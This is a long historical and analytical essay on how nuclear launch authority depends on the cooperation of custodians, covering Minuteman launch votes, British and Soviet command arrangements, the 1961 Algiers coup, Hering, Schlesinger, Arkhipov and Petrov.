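Minuteman crews work in pairs in underground launch centres. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at Delta One, a centre in South Dakota that is now a museum. An alarm would sound, and the two officers would hear a coded order over a loudspeaker. After checking that it was genuine, they would open a small red safe, take a launch key each, strap themselves into their chairs and read through the codes aloud. Then they would turn their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so neither officer could turn both.

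Today's crews also enter the war plan number and the unlocking code from the message. Blair estimates that they could complete their checklist in just over a minute.

The launch crew checks a launch message by comparing its authentication codes with sealed codes from a safe. A match proves only that the sender had access to the message codes, which the command centres hold, so the crew has to trust that the sender was acting for the president.

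The message also does not include a reason for the order. Officers underground would have no independent way to learn whether the country was under attack, so they could not tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. As Feaver told the Senate, they presume that an order from competent authority is legal. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* complains that there are procedures to verify the president's order but few to certify that an attack is justified, a complaint that applies most strongly to these officers.

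If either officer refuses to turn the key, that launch centre does not send its command. The missiles can still go.

### Two votes out of five

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missile silos and five launch centres. Each centre is mainly responsible for ten missiles but can send commands to all 50. When the two officers in a centre turn their keys together, they cast what the Air Force calls a launch vote. Knight-Boyle reports that two of the five votes are enough to launch the squadron's missiles. Air Force publications give the same number. Wiese quotes an officer in charge of codes who says that two separate crews must vote, and a 2016 photograph caption in the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* refers to "two different launch votes enabling a launch."

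The arrangement keeps a single rogue crew from firing. A centre can also try to inhibit a launch, but according to Wiese, several centres together can override it if the launch is authorised. A single dissenting crew therefore cannot hold up the rest of the squadron.

Knight-Boyle writes that the launch would go ahead even if six of the squadron's ten launch officers refused. That is true if the six make up three complete crews, because the other two crews could still cast the two votes required. But a single refusal prevents a crew from voting, so four officers in four different centres could block the launch by leaving only one centre able to vote.

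To see how much refusal the arrangement tolerates, let *p* be the probability that any one crew votes, and suppose that the crews decide independently. The probability that no crew votes is (1 − *p*)^5. The probability that exactly one votes is 5*p*(1 − *p*)^4, because the single vote could come from any of the five centres. In every other case there are at least two votes, so the probability of a launch is

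1 − (1 − *p*)^5 − 5*p*(1 − *p*)^4.

If each crew is as likely to refuse as to obey, *p* is 0.5. The chance of no votes is then 1/32 and the chance of exactly one is 5/32. The squadron therefore has a 26/32 chance of launching, or about 0.81, even though half the crews can be expected to refuse.

The designers wanted the squadron to be able to fire even after an enemy had destroyed some of its launch centres. The missiles respond to the votes that arrive, so a crew that refuses to vote has the same effect as a crew that has been killed. Any system that compensates for lost crews in this way can therefore also launch when some crews refuse.

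Refusals would be more likely to prevent a launch after an attack had destroyed some of the centres. If each crew voted with probability 0.5, the chance of getting two votes would fall from 0.81 with all five centres working to 0.5 with only three. Crews therefore have the least power to refuse in an unprovoked first strike, when all five centres would be working and other people would most want them to refuse.

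These figures again assume independence. If all five crews always made the same choice, the squadron would launch with probability 0.5 instead of 0.81.

The president also has other ways to reach the missiles. The vote from outside a launch centre can come from an airborne command post, and a backup mode requires only one vote. If only one of the five crews has to agree, the chance of a launch at *p* = 0.5 rises to 31/32, or about 0.97.

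An aircraft could launch the missiles even if every crew on the ground refused. Wiese reports that it could do so even if all the crews in a missile complex were "compromised in some way." The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes a description of how control could pass to the aircraft. Crews must respond to a prompt every six hours, and if they are ten minutes late, the missiles start monitoring for a launch command from the air, which people aboard the aircraft must send. If that description is complete, officers who refused to turn their keys might obstruct a launch from the air by staying at their posts and answering the prompts, whereas abandoning their posts in protest would make it easier.

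### Submarines and the letters of last resort

An American missile submarine depends more heavily on each of its officers, because no other crew can vote in their place. The captain and the executive officer, his second-in-command, open a safe to get the key for the firing system. The captain, navigation officer, missile officer and launch control officer reportedly all have to take part in the launch.

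The table compares one submarine with one Minuteman squadron. It assumes that every officer decides independently, that all five of the squadron's centres are working and that a launch needs two votes. If *q* is the chance that an officer obeys, a Minuteman crew votes with probability *q*^2 and the four submariners all act with probability *q*^4.

| Chance that each officer obeys | Chance that a Minuteman crew votes | Chance that the squadron launches | Chance that the submarine launches |
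|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | Above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

If each officer obeys nine times out of ten, the squadron is almost certain to fire, while the submarine fails to fire a third of the time. The table probably understates the submarine's reliability, because its officers would influence one another. It also overstates how easy the land-based force is to stop. The United States has nine Minuteman squadrons, and even if each officer refused half the time, the chance that none would launch is less than 2 percent.

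Submarines need about 15 minutes to fire after the president gives the order. Blair adds that if the order came without any earlier increase in alert, the boats would surface to confirm it. This delay would be useful if a president acted without warning. Bombers take much longer. They carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, and ground crews need 12 to 24 hours to load them. The flight to the edge of enemy territory then takes about eight hours. Commanders can still recall a bomber during the flight, which is impossible with a missile.

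Whose cooperation a president needs depends on the target. Blair expects that the United States would not use its land-based missiles in a strike on North Korea alone, because they would have to fly over Russia and might provoke a Russian response. The order would then go to submarine and bomber crews, who have more opportunity to question it than land-based missile crews do.

According to Blair, American submarine crews have also needed an unlocking code from outside the submarine since 1997. British crews need no such code to fire their Trident missiles, so the safeguard against a rogue captain is that he cannot fire alone. When an order arrives, officers on board authenticate it together. The captain then gives permission to fire, and the weapon engineering officer pulls the trigger.

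Because a British missile submarine needs no code from the government to fire, enough of its crew acting together could launch without the government's consent. Any one of the essential officers could also stop a launch that the government had ordered by refusing to take part. A code would remove only the first of these powers. The second is unusually strong because Britain normally has just one missile submarine on patrol, so no other crew at sea could carry out the order, and getting another boat ready would take time.

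British governments accept this risk so that a submarine can still retaliate after an attack has destroyed London. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and the navy locks each letter in a safe aboard its submarine. The captain may open the letter only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government and that no one with authority is left to give him orders. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

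The letter's contents are secret, but the choices are thought to include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the decision to the captain. An instruction to retaliate is a form of predelegation. If the letter leaves the decision to the captain, he gains the authority to launch as well as the means. In either case he still needs his officers to launch. They would be acting on the wishes of a prime minister who was probably dead, and no government would be left to punish them if they refused.

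## 1961 to 1974: Political crises in Algeria, China and Washington

The British letters are meant for a time when nobody is left to give orders, but custodians may also face two people who claim authority over a weapon at once, or a sole authority who no longer seems fit to use it. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) covers nine countries that had built nuclear weapons, including South Africa but not Israel. In four of them (France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union/Russia), a severe political crisis had affected the security or control of the weapons.

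### The generals and the desert test

In April 1961 France had about 480,000 troops fighting a rebellion in Algeria, which was then legally part of France. President Charles de Gaulle had begun to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April, officers under General Maurice Challe rebelled to stop him. By morning they held Algiers, and about 25,000 soldiers supported them. Far to the south, at Reggan in the Sahara, soldiers and engineers from France's Atomic Energy Commission were preparing the country's fourth nuclear test.

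General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test unit, had charge of the device and reported to Paris. The troops who ran the site also took orders from Paris for the tests, and from the Sahara regional command for local defence. The head of that command, General Gustave Mentré, joined the rebels and told every unit in the region to obey Challe.

Paris told Thiry to fire the device, while Challe, a fellow air force general who knew him well, asked him to wait. Yves Rocard, one of the founders of the French programme, recalled Challe's request as "keep it for us, it will always be useful," and said Thiry answered that they would see. Some witnesses believed that Thiry sided with the rebels for a day, and others that he was merely avoiding a commitment. He fired the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. The coup had collapsed in Algiers about four hours earlier, but the loyalists at Reggan did not know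 that.

For decades, writers said that French scientists in Algeria detonated a nuclear bomb in 1961 to keep it from mutineers. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces the story to a two-page account that Donald Brennan published in 1968, based largely on one unnamed participant. The terrorism scholar Brian Jenkins concluded in 2008, after talking to French officials, that it had never happened. RAND, his own institution, wrote in *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) that the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device." Bruno Tertrais's chapter in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume draws on memoirs, interviews and a document from the French commission, and supports a version between the original story and Jenkins's 2008 conclusion.

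The test was hurried. An order of 30 March had set it for 24 April or later, and the commission then postponed it to 1 May because the device needed more work. De Gaulle learned of the coup early on 22 April and brought the test forward. The formal order to fire on or after the 24th followed the next day. The explosion was weak, with a yield of between 0.7 and 1.2 kilotons according to a leaked official report, against an expected 6 to 18. Pierre Billaud, the commission's senior representative at Reggan, blamed heat and sandstorms for the early release, by five microseconds, of the neutrons that start the chain reaction. He said that in normal circumstances Thiry should have postponed the test. According to another account, technicians had not finished preparing the neutron source when the order came.

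De Gaulle seems to have wanted to show the rebels and the rest of the world who was in charge. Three men who had worked with him, including his defence minister, Pierre Messmer, gave this explanation to the journalist Pierre Abramovici in the 1990s. Tertrais adds that if de Gaulle had feared losing the device, he would have had it destroyed at once.

People at the site did fear losing it. Jean Viard, who led the technical team, thought the rebels might use the device to bargain with Paris, and he and Billaud pressed Thiry to go ahead. Another 424 soldiers had come to Reggan to practise fighting in a nuclear environment, and the base was full of rumours that some units sympathised with the rebels. The site commander kept the armoured troops out in the desert sun under the pretext of an exercise. When the time came to move the nuclear components to the firing tower, Viard sent out a heavily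 guarded convoy with nothing in it, and an engineer drove the real load in a Citroën 2CV. (One witness says they picked the car for its suspension.)

The weather makes Thiry's motives harder to infer. The rising heat was making his instruments unreliable, which was a reason to fire soon, but the winds looked unfavourable for the 24th and better for the 25th. He may have waited the extra day for better winds, to see who was winning, or both.

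If the rebels had captured the device, they could hardly have used it as a weapon. The nuclear components and the conventional explosives were in separate stores at Reggan, 200 to 300 metres apart. An automatic mechanism in the tower, some 50 kilometres away, was to put them together, and the assembled device was not designed to be moved. With the engineers' help, the rebels might have fired it in the tower when they chose. They could also have announced that they had the bomb, which might have impressed wavering officers. But Tertrais found no sign that they planned to seize it, and Challe's call to Thiry looks like an afterthought.

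In the same volume, the political scientists Pauly and Sagan stress that the device's fate depended on Thiry, who seriously considered the rebels' request. He also had a veto over de Gaulle, because standing procedure let him postpone a test and the sandstorms gave him a genuine reason to do so. While the outcome of the coup was in doubt, he could have stalled either side without openly disobeying it.

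The evidence for this is fairly good, but much of it consists of memories recorded decades later, and the available presidential archives contain no details. Messmer said in 1992 that he knew of no rebel pressure to stop the test. Nautilus Institute's *France* warns that think tanks dependent on state and industry money have dominated writing about French nuclear weapons. Tertrais works at a French think tank and got some of his information from the commission. Still, his account is much less flattering to the state than the official announcement of the test, which did not mention the coup.

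### The Cultural Revolution and Lop Nur

China's crisis lasted longer and came closer to real warheads, but the evidence is much thinner. In May 1966, only two years after China tested its first nuclear device, Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign in which young Red Guards and rival factions attacked officials they accused of betraying socialism.

Mark Stokes's China chapter in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume describes three separate groups of custodians. An organisation called 22 Base kept the warheads in Qinghai province, near the factory that made them. Another base ran the test site at Lop Nur, in neighbouring Xinjiang. The new missile force, the Second Artillery, would fire the weapons but had no control over the warheads in peacetime.

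By September 1966 the engineers at the warhead factory had split into rival factions. In October the Second Artillery fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas of western China, and the warhead exploded as planned in Xinjiang. Some observers took this for an unauthorised launch. That seems doubtful, because Nie Rongzhen, the head of the nuclear programme, later called it a "somewhat risky assignment," which suggests that the leaders ordered it. Radical pressure may well have pushed them into taking a reckless risk.

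In January 1967 Mao's nephew, Mao Yuanxin, led a group from a military institute in Harbin in an attempt to occupy nuclear facilities by force. Nie had the group intercepted. The next month Wang Enmao, the commander of the Xinjiang military region, threatened to take over the Lop Nur base unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, according to Stokes.

This is the most quoted episode of the Chinese crisis, and the volume contains two versions of it. In his introduction, Tertrais describes an indirect threat that the Communist Party boss of Xinjiang "is believed to have made" around December 1966. Wang was both party boss and military commander there, so the two versions almost certainly describe the same threat. Neither author quotes Wang's words, and both cite *China Builds the Bomb*, a 1988 history by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, so their accounts may not be independent. Wang probably did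 make a threat, but its date and wording are uncertain, and there is no good evidence that other regional commanders did the same.

Wang would have gained a test range by carrying out his threat. The stockpile was in another province under another organisation, and neither chapter places a nuclear device at Lop Nur when he made the threat. He could have stopped Mao's tests while China was preparing its first hydrogen bomb, but he could not have fired anything at Beijing. Wang was using something Mao valued to bargain for order in his own province, whereas Challe had wanted to overturn his government's policy by force.

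In Qinghai, the warheads themselves were nearer to the fighting. A radical faction from the warhead factory helped occupy the main newspaper building in Xining, the provincial capital. On 23 February 1967 soldiers under the province's deputy military commander, Zhao Yongfu, retook it, killing 169 civilians and injuring 178. On 5 March the premier, Zhou Enlai, authorised martial law in the province and sent the army to take control of the factory. Jia Qianrui, who led the joint command there, had helped choose the warhead storage site in 1958. China tested its hydrogen bomb on 17 June. Stokes reports no case of a faction getting hold of a warhead.

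Tertrais also suggests that the turmoil led China to hurry a test, as France had done, and his introduction lists a December 1967 test that fizzled. The case for this is weak because the test came at least ten months after Wang's threat, and Stokes does not mention it.

By 1969 officers had begun moving the main warhead store to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi, in China's interior. Fear of the factions may have been one reason, but planners had picked the area in 1958, and by 1969 the leadership also feared a Soviet attack on the existing sites. Stokes thinks the Cultural Revolution helps to explain why China still stores most of its warheads centrally and away from its missiles. 22 Base joined the Second Artillery only in 1979, and even then its warheads stayed separate from the missile units.

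Under this arrangement, a missile brigade that mutinies has no warheads to put on its missiles. The arrangement gives much less protection if the leaders themselves are in conflict. In October 1969 the defence minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on higher alert, apparently without Mao's approval. If the two men had then sent 22 Base conflicting orders, its officers would have had to choose between them, as Thiry did.

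### Major Hering's question

Thiry could legally refuse Challe because Challe had no authority to give him orders. In 1973, an American officer asked about an order that came from the president and passed every check.

Major Harold Hering, a former rescue helicopter pilot in Vietnam, lost his place in Minuteman training for asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had asked his instructor the question after class. In Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, Hering recalls assuming that there were "some sort of checks and balances" to prevent one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

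*An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (Slate, 2011), by the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, describes what followed. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out lawful orders, so he had to be able to tell whether an order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know." The board recommended discharging Hering, who had been expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel. After two years of appeals, he left the service and became a lorry driver. Decades later he told Rosenbaum that he would ask the question again, but that he had felt ashamed for years and had perhaps been a poor match for the job.

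The evidence for Hering's story is solid, though much of it comes from him. The *New York Times* reported the board's recommendation at the time. Hering kept a journal in 1973 and later shared it with the historian Alex Wellerstein. *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017) reports that, according to the journal, the Air Force notified Hering of his disqualification in front of his family.

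Hering never had charge of a missile. If he had finished the course and then refused an order, other crews could have launched the missiles without him. His question also posed a real problem for the Air Force, because an officer who wants proof of the president's sanity before he turns his key might never turn it, even after a Soviet attack. But the Air Force could have told him what checks existed higher up. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, later told Rosenbaum that nobody had yet come up with an answer, which suggests why it did not.

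Blair told Rosenbaum about the opposite flaw. He said that as a launch officer he had worked out how to fire a large number of missiles without authorisation (the article gives both 150 and 200). Engineers could address this flaw, and the unlocking codes that Strategic Air Command introduced in 1977 made such a launch harder. An unauthorised person lacks the code, and if he asks the custodians for help, they can stop him by following their normal procedures.

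A lawful president has the code, and the normal procedures are there to carry out his order. To stop him, enough officers would have to break those procedures within minutes, without knowing whether their colleagues agreed. They would also be claiming the right to judge their elected leader unfit, a right that a military officer seizing power might claim too.

### Schlesinger's instruction

A year after Hering asked his question, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly had the same worry. President Nixon was facing impeachment over Watergate and, by many accounts, drinking heavily. He had once told guests at a White House dinner that he could leave the room and, 25 minutes later, 70 million people would be dead. In the best-known version of the story, Schlesinger told military commanders to check any unusual order from Nixon with him before carrying it out. The Japan Times (2021),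 citing a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reported that General Mark Milley knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger" when he took similar precautions in 2021.

Most of the evidence for Schlesinger's scheme to vet Nixon's orders, and cancel them if necessary, originates with Schlesinger himself. The *Washington Post* carried the story on 22 August 1974, about two weeks after Nixon resigned. The Australian website Pearls and Irritations quotes the newspaper's concern about orders to units "outside the normal chain of command," and notes that the historian Gil Troy suspected Schlesinger of leaking the story. The Pentagon's official history, *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, says that Schlesinger told reporters about the scheme. It treats the scheme as fact but cites no document for it at that point.

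In an article for the Warfare History Network, Taylor quotes Schlesinger as saying that in July 1974 he told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that every White House order "had to come to me directly, immediately upon receipt." Brown later said that the president could not normally get an order to the troops without the Pentagon's leaders knowing, because such orders passed through a command centre there. Taylor presents this remark as confirmation of Schlesinger's account, but it would have been true even if Schlesinger had never spoken to Brown.

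Stanley Kutler, a historian of Watergate, rejected the whole story in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. He had found no document or official to support it. On 8 August, the day before Nixon left office, Brown sent commanders a message asking for more vigilance. Two messages went out in Schlesinger's name on 9 August, one thanking the armed forces on the new president's behalf and the other promising him their loyalty. Kutler considered both boilerplate. When he asked senior officers about them years later, Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous," and General Bruce Palmer found it insulting.

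Kutler was right about the missing paper, but his interviews prove less than he thought. The officers resented being reminded to be loyal, but Schlesinger could still have talked privately with Brown. The 8 August message is also harder to dismiss than the other two. Kutler paraphrased it as urging commanders not to be eager to implement the order, and admitted that he did not know what this meant.

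Troy argued in The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?* that nobody would write such an instruction down. He also thought it more believable that Schlesinger had risked his career than that he had invented so wild a story. The first point reasonably explains why no document exists, but it does not replace documentary evidence. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* describes a memorandum of 9 August, the day of the handover, in which President Ford put into effect emergency instructions for using nuclear weapons, under procedures dating from Eisenhower's time. That memorandum came from Ford, however, and does not help establish what Schlesinger had said about Nixon.

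Schlesinger probably did tell Brown something of the kind, but the nuclear part of the story is the least certain. Schlesinger himself referred to "every order," but Brown spoke of troops, and the rumours Kutler collected were mostly about soldiers in Washington or a coup by marines and paratroopers. In these accounts, no launch officer or member of the Pentagon war room confirms receiving the instruction.

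Schlesinger's precaution would also have worked much better against a troop movement. Soldiers take hours to reach a city, which would have given him time to countermand the order. A launch order takes only a minute or two in the war room, so the duty officer would have had to telephone Schlesinger while Nixon waited on another line. The officer might have found some justification in a 1974 Pentagon directive, quoted by Wellerstein, which named the president and the secretary of defense together as the "National Command Authorities." But the directive did not say that both had to agree, and William Perry, secretary of defense in the 1990s, told Wellerstein and his colleagues that the secretary was not in the chain of command at all.

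If Schlesinger gave the instruction, he was claiming a veto that no law gave him. It might have saved many lives under Nixon, but an unelected official with that power could also block a sound president, and nobody had agreed on who would judge a president's fitness. Ford was furious when he learned of the scheme because he thought it undermined the president's authority. Ford dismissed Schlesinger in November 1975, after other quarrels.

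Congress took up the question a month later, when the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (1975) examined launch authority in five countries. Congress held hearings in 1976, and the printed record includes a magazine article about Hering, but the president kept sole authority to order a launch.

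## 1949 to 1983: Shared control in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union seems never to have given its leader the sole authority that Congress left with the American president. The General Secretary of the Communist Party, who led the state in practice, probably had to act together with his defence minister and his most senior general. Outsiders know about the arrangement mainly from memoirs and interviews with a few insiders.

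### Warheads kept apart

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in August 1949. For roughly the next decade, the industry that built the weapons also stored them, assembled them and was responsible for delivering them to the troops, according to Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The early bombs were stored as components that only specialised crews could assemble. Podvig, who runs the research website Russian Nuclear Forces Project, thinks that releasing one would have taken a coordinated decision by the political and military leaders.

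Civilians also had custody of the American bombs in the late 1940s, but they worked for a commission that Congress had created. The Soviet custodians answered to the same leadership as the army. They could obstruct an ambitious general, but they had no independent authority to refuse the ruler.

In 1958 custody of the weapons passed to a new body within the Defence Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, which still has it. The custodians were now military, but separate from the units that would fire the weapons. Soviet bombers did not stand on alert with bombs aboard, and the early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. If an order came, the directorate's troops would take the warheads out of storage, drive them to an agreed point and fit them to the missiles or load them onto the aircraft. The Soviet force in Cuba in 1962 had a similar division of labour. Igor Statsenko commanded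 the missile division and Nikolai Beloborodov the warheads, according to the two generals' reports, published by the National Security Archive.

A leader or missile commander who wanted to start a war therefore needed help from a separate organisation. This check was organisational rather than technical. Units compared the codes in an order with codes that the General Staff, the military's central command body, had given them in advance, but Soviet weapons did not get anything like the American coded locks until much later. The navy was an exception to separate storage, because its crews took custody of their nuclear torpedoes and missiles when these went aboard.

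Missiles in silos ended separate custody for the most powerful land-based weapons. A silo missile could stay ready to fire for long periods, but only if its warhead was on it. From the second half of the 1960s, the warhead specialists fitted the warhead once the missile was in its silo, then handed the armed weapon to the missile crew. The General Staff would send the launch order over ordinary military communications. Soviet planners assumed that a long crisis would precede a war, leaving time to pass on orders or, if necessary, delegate launch authority. In those years, procedure seems to have been almost the only thing preventing a silo crew from launching without authorisation. Shorter-range weapons stayed in the 12th Directorate's stores, where its troops could still withhold them.

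### The preliminary command

The command system that filled this gap came out of a dispute in the late 1960s known as the "small civil war," in which rival missile design bureaus argued for different weapons and different strategies to go with them. A high-level commission settled it by recommending that the Soviet Union absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever weapons survived. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15 percent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive, which would still be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

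A state that plans to fire after an attack needs a way to transmit orders despite the damage, but it does not need to decide in six minutes. The designers could therefore include more checks, and they studied how many people should take part in the decision. They also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig heard this in 2002 from Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s.

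Podvig gives no number for the target. If the designers meant an asteroid a kilometre across, which hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, the chance of an unauthorised launch would have to stay below about 1 in 10,000 over half a century. Engineers can estimate how often a faulty circuit would produce a valid signal, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often several officers would conspire. The target is therefore better evidence of how seriously the designers took the problem than of how safe the system was.

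Their main device was to keep the forces unable to fire. In peacetime the equipment could not physically carry out a launch order, even a genuine one. The leaders first had to issue a preliminary command, which connected the links in the system so that a launch order could travel down them. If satellites or radars reported an attack, the sequence would run roughly as follows:

1. The warning system classifies the alarm as, for example, "a single target," "a group of targets" or "a massive launch." Command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces assess it, though the gravest alarms may go straight to the top while they do so.
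2. The duty officer at the General Staff's command centre checks the alarm and calls the country's leaders into a conference.
3. If they agree, they send the preliminary command.
4. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. The leaders may then order a launch. They may also decide not to, for instance if a single missile looks like an accident.

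Descriptions of this sequence often use three code names, which Tsypkin (2004) distinguishes in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, drawing on a book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet specialist in nuclear command. Cheget is the portable terminal, or nuclear briefcase, through which a leader authorises nuclear use. Senior officials use the Kavkaz network to talk to one another while they decide. Kavkaz connects to Kazbek, a much larger system that links everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who led the General Staff division that served the president's terminal, testified after the 1991 coup that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a terminal, and that all three terminals ran through the central command post.

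The procedure predates the Cheget, the briefcase that Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, said was introduced in 1983. The blog Russian Defense Policy reports from his account that Konstantin Chernenko, who took power in 1984, was the first leader to have officers follow him with one.

Podvig points out that the leaders could issue a preliminary command fairly easily because it was not an order to fire, though it was still a serious step. The command also permitted a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's command centre. This was a form of predelegation, and Perimeter, a system of command missiles, could transmit the launch order. After issuing the preliminary command, the leaders could still refuse to launch while they were alive, but the decision would pass to a few officers if they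 died.

### Who had to agree

Podvig believes that the conference call had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. He admits that there is no reliable information about exactly who was required, but he considers it "almost certain" that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. When a reader asked what would have happened if the leader had demanded an immediate launch, Podvig replied on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project site (2019) that everyone had to go through the same steps and that there was no shortcut.

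*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes one way the designers may have achieved this. The equipment would accept a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal from the warning system. A first strike would produce no such signal, so somebody at the central command post would have to generate it by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the defence minister. The chapter also acknowledges that almost no information about the command system was public.

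Other accounts disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes a Russian system, inherited from the Soviet one, in which permission could come from the president, the defence minister *or* the chief of the General Staff. It adds that the General Staff has direct access to the codes and could launch with or without political permission. Boldyrev, by contrast, testified that cutting off the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Tsypkin notes that Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Boldyrev may have been describing the normal route and Maslyukov the emergency one, but neither man said so in his statement. An early 1990s article in The Moscow Times suggested that ultimate authority under Mikhail Gorbachev had probably rested with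 the Defence Council, a body drawn from the party's ruling Politburo, which would have involved still more people in the decision.

The exact rule matters a great deal. The table is based on the assumption that each of the three men decides independently, and approves a launch with probability 0.1 if he should reject it and 0.9 if Soviet plans called for it. Both probabilities are illustrative.

| Whose approval is enough | A launch they ought to reject goes ahead | A planned retaliation goes ahead |
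|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.271 | 0.999 |
| The leader alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any two of the three | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| The leader and at least one other | 0.019 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.729 |

If the Federation of American Scientists is right that any of the three could give permission, three briefcases were more dangerous than one. If all three had to agree, a reckless launch was very unlikely, but the state would fail to retaliate more than a quarter of the time. Designers who cared most about assured retaliation therefore had reason not to require all three to agree, or to require it only for a first strike. The 2001 chapter's account of the hand-made signal is consistent with a requirement limited to a first strike.

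The three men's choices were not independent, since a minister who owed his post to the General Secretary would be inclined to follow him. But a Soviet leader also depended on his senior colleagues, who had removed Nikita Khrushchev from power in 1964, so the minister's agreement was probably more than a formality.

The rule is still unclear today. The analyst Michael Kofman told Coffee or Die Magazine that a Russian launch requires the president's authority, but that it is unclear whether this is enough. Russian Life (2025) asserts that the other two terminals must confirm his order.

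### Arkhipov on submarine B-59

The most famous Soviet refusal took place at sea, before the preliminary command existed. On 1 October 1962 four diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo in its crew's custody. According to the National Security Archive (2012), their captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the boat, which amounted to predelegation. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. The State Department had told the Soviet Foreign Ministry that American forces would signal submarines to surface by dropping small explosive charges, but the captains later said this message never reached them.

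On the evening of 27 October, American destroyers forced one of the boats, B-59, to the surface. In the usual account, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had begun and ordered a nuclear launch, which required the consent of all three senior officers aboard. One of the others agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused. National Geographic's *You and almost everyone you know owe your life to this man* (2016) gives this account but calls the details controversial.

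American deck logs confirm the chase, the explosive signals and the surfacing. The evidence for what the officers said to one another is much weaker, and the two main accounts do not match.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, recalled that the crisis happened while the submarine was submerged. In his account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now" and go down with honour. Orlov mentions no vote, but says that Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

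Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, said the incident happened after B-59 had surfaced. In 2012 he told Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive (2022) that searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft had convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaller and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

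Ketov was not aboard. The Archive cites him, Orlov and two other officers of B-59 as confirming that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but acknowledges that none of the four witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov witnessed it, but his only known public account, from a conference in 1997, is evasive. He said that aircraft had flown 20 to 30 metres above the tower and fired more than 300 shells, and that a captain in that position *could* have dived and assumed he was at war. He did not mention his own part, and used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline.

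The commanders did not mention any such incident in their December 1962 report. The Archive infers that they wanted to hide it, which is plausible, but they would also have left it out if Savitsky had merely lost his temper for a minute. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), calls the evidence oral history and not particularly convincing. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* presents more than 30 documents on the Cuban crisis that Russia's Defence Ministry declassified in May 2022. In October 2022, the Archive was still waiting for the records of the submarine operation itself.

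Savitsky probably did talk about using the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to talk him out of it. It is doubtful that the officers held a formal vote. Orlov says Savitsky controlled his own anger before he consulted the other two officers, while Ketov says Arkhipov calmed him down. Neither describes Arkhipov withholding consent that the captain needed. If Ketov was right, a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to step in.

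The danger was real, even if later retellings have exaggerated the story. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using their nuclear weapons more than once. The navy gave a captain a live weapon, a spoken rule and unreliable communications with his superiors, which left a great deal to the judgement of the men on board.

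### Petrov and the false alarm

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no weapons under his control. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the early-warning satellites, when a computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it reported several more and raised the alarm to "missile attack." His crew found no fault in the equipment, but they could not see any launches in the satellite picture. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

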